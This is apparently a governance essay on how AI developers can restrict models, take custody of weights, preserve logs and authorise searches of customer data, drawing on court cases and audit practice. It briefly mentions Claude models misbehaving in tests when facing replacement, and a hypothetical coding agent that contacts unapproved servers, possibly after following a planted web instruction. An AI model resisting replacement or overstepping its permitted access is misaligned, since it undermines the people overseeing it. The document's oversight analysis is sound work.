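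The example assumes that the review is always right. If it caught only half of the mistaken withdrawals, waiting for it would save just $160,000, and the case for acting first would be stronger.

With a perfect review, acting first is better if the warning has more than about a 12% chance of being correct. A milder restriction lowers that threshold. If the team could switch customers to an older model at a cost of $10,000 an hour, with no lasting damage, acting first would be worthwhile above about 2%. This gives developers a good reason to keep an older model ready to run.

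During an emergency, a product manager can look up the revenue that an outage would cost, while the oversight team may have to guess how much harm a security flaw will do to strangers. People tend to give more weight to the figure they can measure. Agreeing on rough estimates of both for each system beforehand would help, because nobody would yet have a particular decision to defend.

For some customers, a sudden withdrawal could be as dangerous as the fault. If a model helps run a hospital or a weapons system, a mistaken shutdown might kill people. The same calculation could then favour waiting or letting the customer decide.

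### Stopping emergencies from becoming routine

A developer that accepts this argument needs an emergency exception, a rule that lets someone restrict a system immediately and seek approval afterwards. The usual objection is that emergency powers tend to become routine. If staff can avoid a tedious approval process by calling a problem urgent, they will judge more problems to be urgent. A restriction can also outlast the danger, because the person who lifts it will get the blame if something goes wrong.

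Carlucci and colleagues describe a related kind of drift, using a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to a hazard. In their example, staff grant exceptions to permission rules and remove alarms that have never caught anything. Each decision is reasonable, but staff make them all under the same pressure to work faster, and together the decisions weaken the controls. The study relies on public documents, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does. The exceptions in the example loosen controls, whereas an emergency restriction tightens them, but staff could come to depend on either shortcut in the same way.

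One common approach is to make emergency restrictions expire quickly. For example, an on-call employee might be able to withdraw a model for 48 hours, after which the restriction would end unless someone renewed it with written reasons. Automatic expiry works well for a blocked account or a tightened classifier, but it is risky for a model that may be dangerous, because the model could return to service just because a reviewer was ill. It would be safer to keep the restriction in place and pass the overdue decision to someone more senior.

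A short time limit also achieves little if renewal is automatic. Ten renewals of a 48-hour restriction would add 20 days. On September 1, OpenAI was still "temporarily" holding back some smaller training runs and gave no end date. That may have been prudent, but an employee whose work had stopped would have had no deadline to cite.

The other answer is to have the decision reviewed by someone other than the employee who ordered the restriction or the product manager who wants it lifted. The reviewer should also see how often staff have used the exception and how many of the warnings proved false.

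In the coding example, a team that rightly acts on every warning with more than a 12% chance of being correct will still withdraw the agent by mistake quite often. If a team's emergency restrictions always turn out to be justified, it may be waiting too long to act.

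## Taking custody of weights and preserving logs

Withdrawing a model from customers doesn't stop employees from running it or the company from deleting logs on its normal schedule. An oversight team that wants to find out what went wrong, or to stop colleagues from using the model, may therefore need to take custody of the weights, the logs or both.

### Ways to seize a model

| Method | Can the product line still run the model? | Can the developer undo it? |
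|---|---|---|
| Freezing a copy as evidence | Yes | Yes, by destroying the copy |
| Moving the weights to storage the product line can't reach | No, if the move includes every copy | Yes |
| Revoking the keys that decrypt the weights | Only on servers that have already loaded them | Yes, if somebody keeps the keys |
| Deleting the weights | No, if no copy survives | No |

Staff freeze a copy of the weights by duplicating them and recording a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Anyone can compute the hash again later, and if it matches, they can be confident that the copy hasn't changed.

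The weights alone may not reproduce what users saw, because a model's answers also depend on the system prompt, the classifiers and the serving software. An investigator would therefore want a record of the whole system before anyone started to repair it. For example, when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to make it less sycophantic, users benefited but could no longer talk to the more sycophantic version. OpenAI presumably kept the old prompt.

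Moving the weights is hard because a large developer may have copies in several data centres, in backups and with cloud companies. Revoking the decryption keys is quicker because it immediately makes every copy that depends on them unusable. But a server that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep running the model until somebody stops it.

### Why copying is different

Unlike a detective who seizes a gun, an oversight team that copies a model leaves the original with the product team, which may not notice. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer did not seize stereo equipment by writing down its serial numbers, because this did not meaningfully interfere with anyone's possession of it. By the same reasoning, a court might not consider making a frozen copy of a model to be a seizure.

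A developer should still control copying, because each copy gives thieves another target. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. Investigators' storage could also be a weak point if the security team watches it less closely than the main servers.

Some security controls would also make it harder for an investigator to copy the weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the files are very large, stealing them would take a long time, and Anthropic can block the traffic if it sees unusual bandwidth use. An investigator would face the same limit. If it were ten megabytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 56 hours, and the monitoring software might not be able to distinguish the copy from a theft.

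To avoid both problems, an oversight team could leave the weights file where it is and take custody by encrypting it with a new key that the product line doesn't have.

### Who may touch the weights

Developers' rules on access to weights are mostly meant to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, did much to shape them. It listed 38 ways to attack a developer and set out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the best-resourced states. It advised developers to keep their weights on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) refers to the fourth of RAND's levels in recommending how the industry should protect more dangerous models, though Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level on its own.

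In May 2025, Anthropic described the controls it had introduced for Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that an attacker who takes over one employee's account will reach the weights. OpenAI's multi-party approval for unreleased weights works similarly.

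Anthropic's procedure already has several features of a warrant, including a stated reason, a second decision-maker and a time limit. But Anthropic describes the second person's role as "peer review", so the approver may be a colleague on the same team. Peer review makes theft harder, since a thief would need to deceive or recruit two people, but it wouldn't make the approver neutral in a dispute between the oversight team and the product line.

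The rules determine whether a person may access the weights, but not whether the oversight function may take them away from the people who normally hold them. Anthropic's list of duties for its Responsible Scaling Officer doesn't include custody of weights, although the list is not exhaustive. OpenAI's response teams can act to "mitigate and contain" an incident, which might include locking up a model, but its framework doesn't mention that.

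The two-person rule could obstruct an investigation. If the only people who can approve access work for the executive whose model is under suspicion, they can refuse or delay the oversight team's request. It would be safer to let the team get its second approval from someone outside the product line than to exempt it from the rule, because attackers would target an exempt team's accounts.

Anthropic comes closest to addressing this problem in its recommendations for models that can automate AI research. It says developers of such models should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could do little to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". An oversight function that could deny the chief executive access to a model would be one such control. But this is a recommendation to the industry,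 and the security standard Anthropic introduced in 2025 does not cover sophisticated insiders.

### Preserving logs before they disappear

Preserving logs is usually more urgent than taking custody of weights. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days, a product manager who would rather not know what is in them can avoid finding out by waiting until they are deleted.

Preserving a conversation doesn't require anyone to read it, so a developer can sensibly demand less evidence for preservation than for inspection. US law makes a similar distinction. Under the Stored Communications Act, the police can, without a judge's approval, require a provider to preserve someone's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they apply for a warrant or other legal process. An oversight team could likewise save the logs before it is settled who may read them.

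Anthropic has a procedure for preserving some business customers' conversations beyond the usual period. It says it does this rarely, for example when a safety review has confirmed severely harmful content that an investigation needs. Some of these customers encrypt their stored data with a key they control, and could ordinarily make the data unreadable by withdrawing the key. Anthropic re-encrypts each conversation it preserves so that it no longer depends on the customer's key. The customer then can't block the investigation's access to that conversation, but all their other data stays under their key.

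Anthropic tells the customer about each preservation through the feed that reports when its employees read something, with the same details and deadline. Preservation usually follows a human review, but automated safety software can also start it. Anthropic sends the notice in both cases.

This narrow form of seizure applies to specific content, and the customer finds out about it quickly. The notice might alert a customer who is under investigation, but by then the customer can't destroy the preserved material. The main weaknesses are that Anthropic mentions no approval from outside the investigating team, and that the notice has no field for when the preservation will end.

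### The court orders against OpenAI

In 2025, a US court made OpenAI preserve conversations on a much larger scale. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and suspected that users were deleting chats in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In January, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, at first refused to make OpenAI save everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete.

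In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, OpenAI still hadn't told Judge Wang by May 2025 whether it would preserve its output logs without a court order. On May 13, she ordered the company to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law called for its deletion (Wang, 2025).

The order was clear enough that OpenAI's engineers could easily tell which records it covered, but it was also very broad. It applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to many business customers who used OpenAI's models through their own software. It exempted only the Enterprise and Edu plans and customers with zero data retention. The warrant that the king's messengers used against John Entick was similarly clear but broad, since it covered all his papers.

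Most of the people affected had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and OpenAI did not tell them about the order until June 5, according to VentureBeat (2025). In late June, district judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some users probably were infringing copyright, but people also delete chats about their health, marriages and jobs.

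The best argument for the order is that deleted chats can't be recovered, and the publishers couldn't identify the relevant ones before anyone had looked. Preservation also intruded less than disclosure would have. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company stored the chats separately, and only a small, audited legal and security team could access them. Wang treated the order as temporary, though it lasted more than four months, and told the two sides to plan a sample to test whether deleted chats differed from the rest.

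OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. From then on, it had to save new logs only from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains that the publishers had named, many of them apparently news sites. This narrower requirement matched what the publishers needed far better than the original order. They may not have been able to define it in May, but a court or an oversight team that starts with a broad order can set an early date for replacing it with a narrower one.

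### Handing over 20 million conversations

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not giving the saved chats to anyone. But the publishers had also asked to examine ordinary ChatGPT conversations, initially 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI. OpenAI itself proposed a sample of 20 million (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*), then asked to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats.

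Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) said more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the publishers' claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that Wang had given enough weight to privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

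Wang thought that removing identifying details, together with the court's existing confidentiality order, would protect users. National Law Review's *Your ChatGPT Chats Are about to Become Evidence* (2025) questioned this, because people type names, addresses and intimate details into the conversations themselves. It also objected that nobody had asked or notified the users.

A complete sample has some advantages. If OpenAI had chosen the search terms, the publishers would have had to trust it to find the evidence against itself. A random sample also shows how often something happens, which selected examples can't. An oversight team measuring how often a model misbehaves would need unselected conversations for the same reason, though perhaps far fewer than 20 million, and software could do most of the reading.

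In March 2026, Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). By contrast, the order to release the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations concerned a single named user. The judge allowed OpenAI to conceal only one person's name and practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

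The publishers later accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August 2026, OpenAI told the court that it had not violated the preservation order or misrepresented what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

A company that keeps the evidence against itself can be accused of hiding some of it even if it has done nothing wrong, and so can a product team within a company. If the team keeps the only logs of its model's behaviour and some go missing, colleagues will find it hard to tell an accident from a cover-up. This is a good reason to give preserved logs to someone outside the product line, even if the product team is honest.

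### Deleting a model

Regulators have sometimes made companies destroy models. In 2021, the FTC ordered Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built with users' photos. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. If the company had deleted only the photos, it would have kept most of the benefit of using them. The FTC applied the same reasoning in its order against Ring.

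These orders show that a company may have to give up a model because of how it obtained the data, however well the model behaves. But they do little to justify giving an internal team the power to delete models. The FTC acted from outside after an investigation, and the companies agreed to the terms. An oversight team that discovers wrongly obtained data should report it and may recommend deletion, but the weights could also be evidence of what the company did. US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records it had a duty to keep for a lawsuit. If a safety team destroyed a model, even in good faith, the company could appear to be hiding evidence.

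In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It said that some users are attached to older models, that researchers can still learn from them, and that some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. More speculatively, it thought that models might have preferences or interests that deserve consideration.

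Under this promise, an internal team at Anthropic could lock away a released model but not delete it. That helps investigators, who may want to re-examine a model years later, but it means Anthropic has to protect a growing collection of old weights from theft. The promise also doesn't cover experimental models that employees hardly use. Those are the models a manager could delete with the least risk of anyone noticing, because few people would know they existed.

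Deletion is rarely urgent enough to justify leaving it to one team. A developer can encrypt the weights and divide the key among, say, five people, so that rebuilding it takes any three of them. Nobody could then run the model alone, and the company could still restore it. Destroying the key later would have the same effect as deleting the weights, provided no unencrypted copy remained.

Deleting the weights might be justified, as an exception, during an attack if intruders were about to reach them and the company had no other way to protect them. Even then, cutting the network connection would often be quicker, and deletion would not help if the intruders already had a copy.

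### Weights that nobody can take back

All of these powers depend on the developer's control of the weights. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. OpenAI could stop distributing them, but it holds no key that would stop people who already have copies from running, altering or sharing them.

Weights in a customer's possession are nearly as hard to recover. Anthropic can't shut down the Claude models on the US military's classified networks, and could recover them only with the military's cooperation. It has more control over weights held by commercial hosts, because it requires them to have security controls equivalent to its own, including approval for access to model deployments. But the host's employees would still have to seize the weights, and Anthropic would have to rely on them to find every copy.

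If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the oversight function has to raise any objections before release. After release, it could still examine the developer's own copy, but it would have no logs of what other people's copies had done.

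## What a written authorisation should contain, and whether it is worth the delay

Internal auditors and judges have reached opposite conclusions about how much an investigator should be able to see. Auditors want unrestricted access, because the people under review could otherwise hide their mistakes. An audit charter leaves nearly everything to the auditor's discretion, and the IIA counts even slowness in providing information as interference. Judges want access to be narrow, so that searchers can't look through whatever interests them. In *Marron v. United States* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when officers take things under a warrant, "nothing is left to the discretion of the officer".

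Gomez and colleagues argue convincingly that someone who can read only a company's policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works. They think auditors should say they can give only "limited assurance" if the developer withholds the technical evidence.

The judges also have a good argument, as a 2022 case at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, shows. Its internal auditors were trying to find out which employees were leaking information to the press. *TikTok's latest data privacy blunder will 'significantly' undermine public trust* (Wagner, 2022) reports that members of the team opened data from journalists' TikTok accounts, including their IP addresses, to work out whether the journalists had been in contact with staff. An outside law firm discovered this after Forbes reported that ByteDance employees planned to track some Americans' locations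 through the app.

According to Rappler, ByteDance dismissed its chief internal auditor, Chris Lepitak, and Lepitak's manager resigned. That manager reported to ByteDance's chief executive. The IIA would have had Lepitak report to the board, but this might not have helped the journalists, because directors can dislike leaks as much as executives do. Independence from management protects an investigation from interference but does little to protect outsiders whose data the investigators can open.

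### Dividing access by whose information it is

A developer could reconcile the two traditions by requiring its oversight staff to get specific authorisation for some kinds of access but not others. This is an original proposal, which no law requires and no developer is known to have adopted. Oversight staff would have standing access to the developer's own records and controls, such as test results, incident reports, classifier settings and access logs. They would need specific authorisation to open other people's data or take custody of model weights. In an emergency, they could restrict a system first and seek approval afterwards.

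Standing access to company records doesn't intrude on outsiders' privacy, and it makes problems much harder for the product line to hide. Customers' conversations need more protection because the customers usually can't object. Taking custody of weights can stop colleagues' work and may create another copy that could be stolen. Restrictions are different because, as the earlier calculation showed, withdrawing a system on a warning that is probably false can still do less harm than leaving it running during a review.

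Reviewers could still open flagged conversations under general rules about what the software may flag. They would need a specific authorisation only if they chose the target themselves or wanted to read well beyond the flagged conversation.

Under this scheme, ByteDance's auditors could still have checked which employees had opened the leaked documents, but they would have needed permission to look up a journalist's account. The rule would have to cover data such as IP addresses as well as the text of messages.

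The case is harder when the only evidence of a developer's own failure is in its customers' conversations. If a model were putting security flaws into customers' code, the oversight team could see the alerts and test results without asking, but would need permission to read the transcripts. If the approver refused, the team could tell the board that it could give only limited assurance about the model, and why. The board would then know that the approver had refused access, but that is a poor substitute for knowing what the transcripts contained.

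Employees' messages don't fit neatly into either category. A product manager's message about a failed safety test is clearly a company record, but a search for everyone who has spoken to a journalist or an outside evaluator could expose a whistleblower, so it would be sensible to require an authorisation for any such search.

### The fields of an authorisation

An authorisation needs eight fields, each of which prevents a different abuse.

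| Field | What it should state | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Facts relied on | What happened, who or what detected it, and how reliable that source is | Searching on a hunch and finding a reason afterwards |
| System and accounts | The model, the accounts and the dates | Wandering into unrelated people's records |
| Acts allowed | Whether staff may read, copy, preserve or move something | Treating permission to look as permission to take |
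| People allowed | Names, not teams | Sharing the material with curious colleagues |
| Expiry | A date and time | Keeping access after the reason for it has gone |
| Approver | A named person outside both the product line and the investigating team | Approving one's own request |
| Notice | Who will hear about the search, when, and the reason for any delay | Secret searches that nobody can challenge |
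| Closing report | What staff opened, found and kept | Exceeding the limits unnoticed |

All of this should be in the authorisation itself, even if the request that led to it was more detailed. In *Groh v. Ramirez*, the US Supreme Court held a search warrant invalid because it did not describe the items to be seized, although the application for it did. At an AI developer, the engineer who retrieves the logs also needs to see the limits.

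Investigators rarely know exactly what they will find, so they tend to add a catch-all phrase to the warrant. Welty's *Particularly Describing the Evidence to Be Seized under a Search Warrant* reports that US courts generally accept such a phrase if it refers to a specific offence. In *Andresen v. Maryland* (1976), officers were investigating a property lawyer for defrauding a buyer. Their warrant listed particular documents and added other evidence of "crime", which the US Supreme Court took to mean only that fraud. In *Cassady v. Goering* (2009), by contrast, officers had grounds to search a farm for evidence of marijuana growing, but their warrant covered evidence of any criminal activity, and a federal appeals court held it too broad. Welty suggests that officers name the offence and list the categories of evidence they want, so that a court can interpret the catch-all in light of the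 list.

A date limit matters too. In a sex-trafficking case, the FBI obtained one warrant for certain categories of a suspect's Microsoft emails and others for almost everything in her Facebook account. The Eleventh Circuit (2017), another appeals court, approved the Microsoft warrant but was troubled that it had no date limit. It criticised the Facebook warrants because the FBI could have limited its request to messages exchanged with other suspects during the period of the suspected crime. Those messages might then have justified a wider search.

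The court was not persuaded by the government's reliance on cases in which investigators seized a whole hard drive. It reasoned that a suspect can hide files on a hard drive under misleading names, whereas Facebook can send exactly the data that investigators request. An AI developer can usually search its own logs by account and date, so it has little excuse for opening a customer's whole history to examine one afternoon's work.

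### Enforcing the limits

A written limit is weak if the reviewer can still see everything. Gomez and colleagues describe three ways to control auditors' access to sensitive information, and a developer could use all three to enforce an authorisation.

A person's access tier depends on their role. Generalist auditors can read policies and governance documents through ordinary company systems, but only technical evaluators can examine weights, records of adversarial tests or evidence from security incidents.

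The evaluators do this in a clean room, a workspace where they can study material but not take it away. It has no outside network connection, blocks the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything they do. To see the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, they might have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

Time limits end a person's access after a set period, and rate limits cap how much they can request. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, time- and rate-limited access to inspect the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. For a search of customer data, the authorisation could set the cap. If it covers 37 conversations, the software can block access to any more.

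Gomez and colleagues mainly want to stop secrets from leaking, so these controls protect the developer better than they protect its users. A reviewer in a clean room couldn't take a former partner's conversations out but could still read them. The clean room should therefore contain only the records that the authorisation covers, and somebody other than the reviewer should load them.

### One search, authorised well and badly

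Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to write software. Early on March 3, the developer's monitoring software detects the agent connecting to three outside servers without permission. The developer's on-call employee immediately blocks the agent's internet access under the emergency exception and preserves its logs. The oversight team now wants to read them. The table compares a specific authorisation for this search with a vague one.

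| Field | Specific version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Facts relied on | The monitor recorded 214 connections to three unapproved servers between 1:10 and 2:25 a.m. on March 3. The customer's administrator says nobody there allowed them. About one in ten of the monitor's alerts this year was false. | Possible safety issue |
| System and accounts | This agent only, March 1–3. Network records for all its sessions, and conversations from the 37 sessions that contacted the servers. | All logs relevant to safety |
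| Acts allowed | Read the records in the clean room and keep the preserved copy. No other copying and no changes to the model. | Any necessary action |
| People allowed | Two named reviewers, and a named engineer to load the records | The safety team and others as needed |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. on March 6 | When the issue is resolved |
| Approver | The safety officer on duty, by name | The head of the safety team |
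| Notice | The customer's security contact, by 6 p.m. on March 4 | If appropriate |
| Closing report | To the board's safety committee by March 13, listing the sessions opened, the cause, and any data the agent sent out | If requested |

The specific version lets two people read 37 conversations over about three days. That should often be enough to tell whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed an instruction an attacker planted on a web page, or did what someone at the freight company told it to. The reviewers can't look at the company's other agents or any other customer.

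If they found a planted instruction, other customers' agents might have followed it too. The team could then request a second authorisation for software to search every customer's network records for the three server addresses, without showing anyone the conversations. It could then ask to read the sessions that matched. The second search would be far wider, but the team would have evidence to justify it. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that the FBI might have had such evidence for a wider search if it had started with fewer messages.

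The vague version allows all of this from the start, and much more. Almost any log is relevant to safety in some way, so the team could open any customer's conversations from any date and show them to anyone who seemed useful. ByteDance's auditors could have used the same wording to look up journalists, since a leak is arguably a security problem. "Any necessary action" might let the team withdraw the model from everybody. Because the wording sets no limits, nobody could show afterwards that the team had exceeded its authorisation.

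Courts sometimes uphold loosely worded warrants. Welty describes *United States v. Castro* (2018), in which a federal appeals court accepted a warrant for evidence of "a crime" because the context made clear that it meant a series of armed robberies. A company usually has no judge to interpret its authorisation, and naming the incident takes a minute.

The specific version could still be too narrow. If the agent had first contacted the servers in February, the reviewers would need to go back to the approver, and they might not realise this.

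### Is prior approval worth the delay?

In the freight company's case, an hour spent on the form would probably do little harm, because the on-call employee has already stopped the connections and saved the logs. Delay would matter more if other agents were still doing the same thing and only the transcripts showed how to stop them. A developer could handle most such cases by keeping an approver on call who can agree by phone, as long as somebody writes down the terms at the time.

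Requiring approval before the oversight team reads records therefore seems worth the delay if the team can restrict a system and preserve its records without waiting. Otherwise it probably isn't, because the agent would keep running and the logs would get closer to their deletion date while the team sought approval.

Some staff will want an emergency exception for reading as well. Hospitals have let staff open a patient's record without the usual permission if they declare a need. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined one hospital's access logs in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* and found that staff used the exceptions too often for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian research in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

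These figures don't show that staff were snooping, because staff may have needed the records for their work. If so, the ordinary rules were too strict. But Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could feasibly check the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons were uninformative or came from a predefined list. The reason codes that Anthropic sends to some business customers could have the same weakness if a developer relied on them alone.

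A developer would notice overuse of emergency restrictions more easily than overuse of emergency reading, because users complain when a service stops but can't complain if they never learn that staff read their content. This is a good reason to let staff restrict a service before they have authorisation but make them wait for it before reading, except perhaps when somebody's life is in immediate danger.

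#### Approval could become routine

An approver may stop paying attention, as some of Utah's judges apparently did with warrants. The people filling in the form can become careless too. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million cases in which staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode a warning about a patient's medicines. Staff selected no reason in 37.7% of these cases. They typed their own in only 13,461, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC".

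A developer that required authorisation only for unusual searches would handle far fewer forms than those hospitals had alerts. An approver who receives three requests a day has time to ask questions. The developer could audit a sample of decisions and occasionally submit a deliberately defective request to see whether the approver catches it. Even if the approver skims the form, an auditor can later compare it with the record of what staff opened.

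#### A request could warn the product line

If a product engineer has to retrieve the logs, the head of product may hear about an investigation before it starts and have time to delete messages or prepare an explanation. To prevent this, oversight staff must be able to preserve records without the product line's help, and the approver must keep the request confidential until the reviewers finish.

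Taking custody of weights quietly is harder, because people notice when a model stops working. The team could first freeze a copy as evidence and take the original out of use later. A customer under suspicion presents a similar problem, and the approver could postpone the notice for a stated reason and until a stated date.

#### Managers could use approval as a veto

Anyone who can approve a search can also refuse it. An approver who disliked scrutiny, or wanted to please a manager who did, might call every request too broad or not reply.

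The IIA's auditors report interference to the board. An AI developer could go further by sending any request left unanswered for four hours to a member of the board's safety committee, requiring written reasons for each refusal, and reporting the number of refusals to the board every quarter. The approver should be able to refuse because the request has too few facts behind it or the search is too broad, but not because the investigation is embarrassing or comes a week before a product launch.

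### Who should approve a search?

A developer has at least four candidates for the role of approver. The ratings in the table are judgements made on the assumption that the approver has no part in the investigation.

| Approver | Neutrality | Speed | Technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company lawyer | Medium, because the lawyer's client is the company | Minutes or hours | Usually low |
| Separate safety officer | Medium, or high if the board controls the officer's pay and dismissal | Minutes or hours | High |
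| Board committee | High if its members are independent | Days, or hours if one member is on call | Usually low |
| Outside reviewer | High, unless the company can easily replace the reviewer | Hours if already under contract, otherwise weeks | Varies |

A lawyer is used to weighing evidence and keeping secrets but also has a duty to protect the company, which may prefer not to have a written record of its model's faults. A safety officer is more likely to understand why 214 connections to unknown servers are worrying. But the officer can't also run the oversight team, because that would recreate the problem in *Coolidge*, where the official who signed the warrant was in charge of the investigation.

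Outsiders are better placed to refuse a request, provided the company can't choose someone more agreeable next time. One weakness of Microsoft's plan to consult a former judge was that it left the company free to do this. Having an outsider approve a search exposes fewer secrets than an outsourced audit, since the approver needs to see the request but not usually the logs. It is also much quicker, since even the rapid audit reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks.

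No single approver suits every search, so a developer could divide the decisions. The safety officer on duty could decide ordinary requests. An outside reviewer could decide when the company is the victim, or when the target is a journalist, a critic or an employee who has raised concerns. The board committee could hear appeals and decide whether to move a model's weights to where the product line can't access them, since that is rare and expensive. A small developer that couldn't afford a separate safety officer might share an outside reviewer with other companies.

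Under this arrangement, someone outside ByteDance would have decided whether to open the journalists' accounts. That person might also have made a mistake, but would have had less reason to care who was leaking.

### After an unauthorised search

A company could limit what it does with the results of an unauthorised search, even though it can't exclude evidence the way a court can. It could use them to repair the model and warn people in danger, but not to discipline an employee, identify a journalist's source or gain an advantage over a customer. An unauthorised search for a leaker would then achieve very little, and the company could still act on a dangerous fault.

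This rule would be awkward if the search uncovered serious misconduct by an employee. The company could ask an approver who hadn't seen the results whether the facts known beforehand would have justified the search. If so, it could use the evidence and deal with the missing authorisation separately.

The penalty should depend on why the person searched. A reviewer who opens an extra conversation by mistake, and reports it, probably needs only a correction. Someone who looks up a journalist to identify their source should lose access immediately and probably their job. If a developer punished honest mistakes severely, its reviewers would hide them or avoid difficult investigations.

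ByteDance dismissed three members of the audit team, and a fourth person resigned, according to Wagner. Asian Lite's *TikTok employees inappropriately obtained data of US journalists* (2022) reports that the company also removed the department's access to US data. Removing access was drastic, but it didn't depend on the remaining auditors behaving well. An AI developer couldn't shut its oversight team out of every log without giving up much of its oversight. It could instead stop the team from retrieving records itself and have a separate engineer supply only what an authorisation covered.

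The developer should also notify the people whose data its staff opened, since those people may have a complaint under privacy law or their contracts. A company investigating its own breach will be tempted to call it minor, so it would be safer for an outsider to examine the reviewer's earlier searches and report to the board.

Regulators can sometimes act even if nobody has caught an employee snooping. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data* (2020) describes an audit of eight healthcare providers, seven of which were fined up to 30 million kronor. The authority mainly examined whether the providers had analysed staff's needs and the risks before granting access to patients' records. An AI developer that gave its whole safety team access to every conversation and relied on their good intentions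 would have trouble passing a similar audit.
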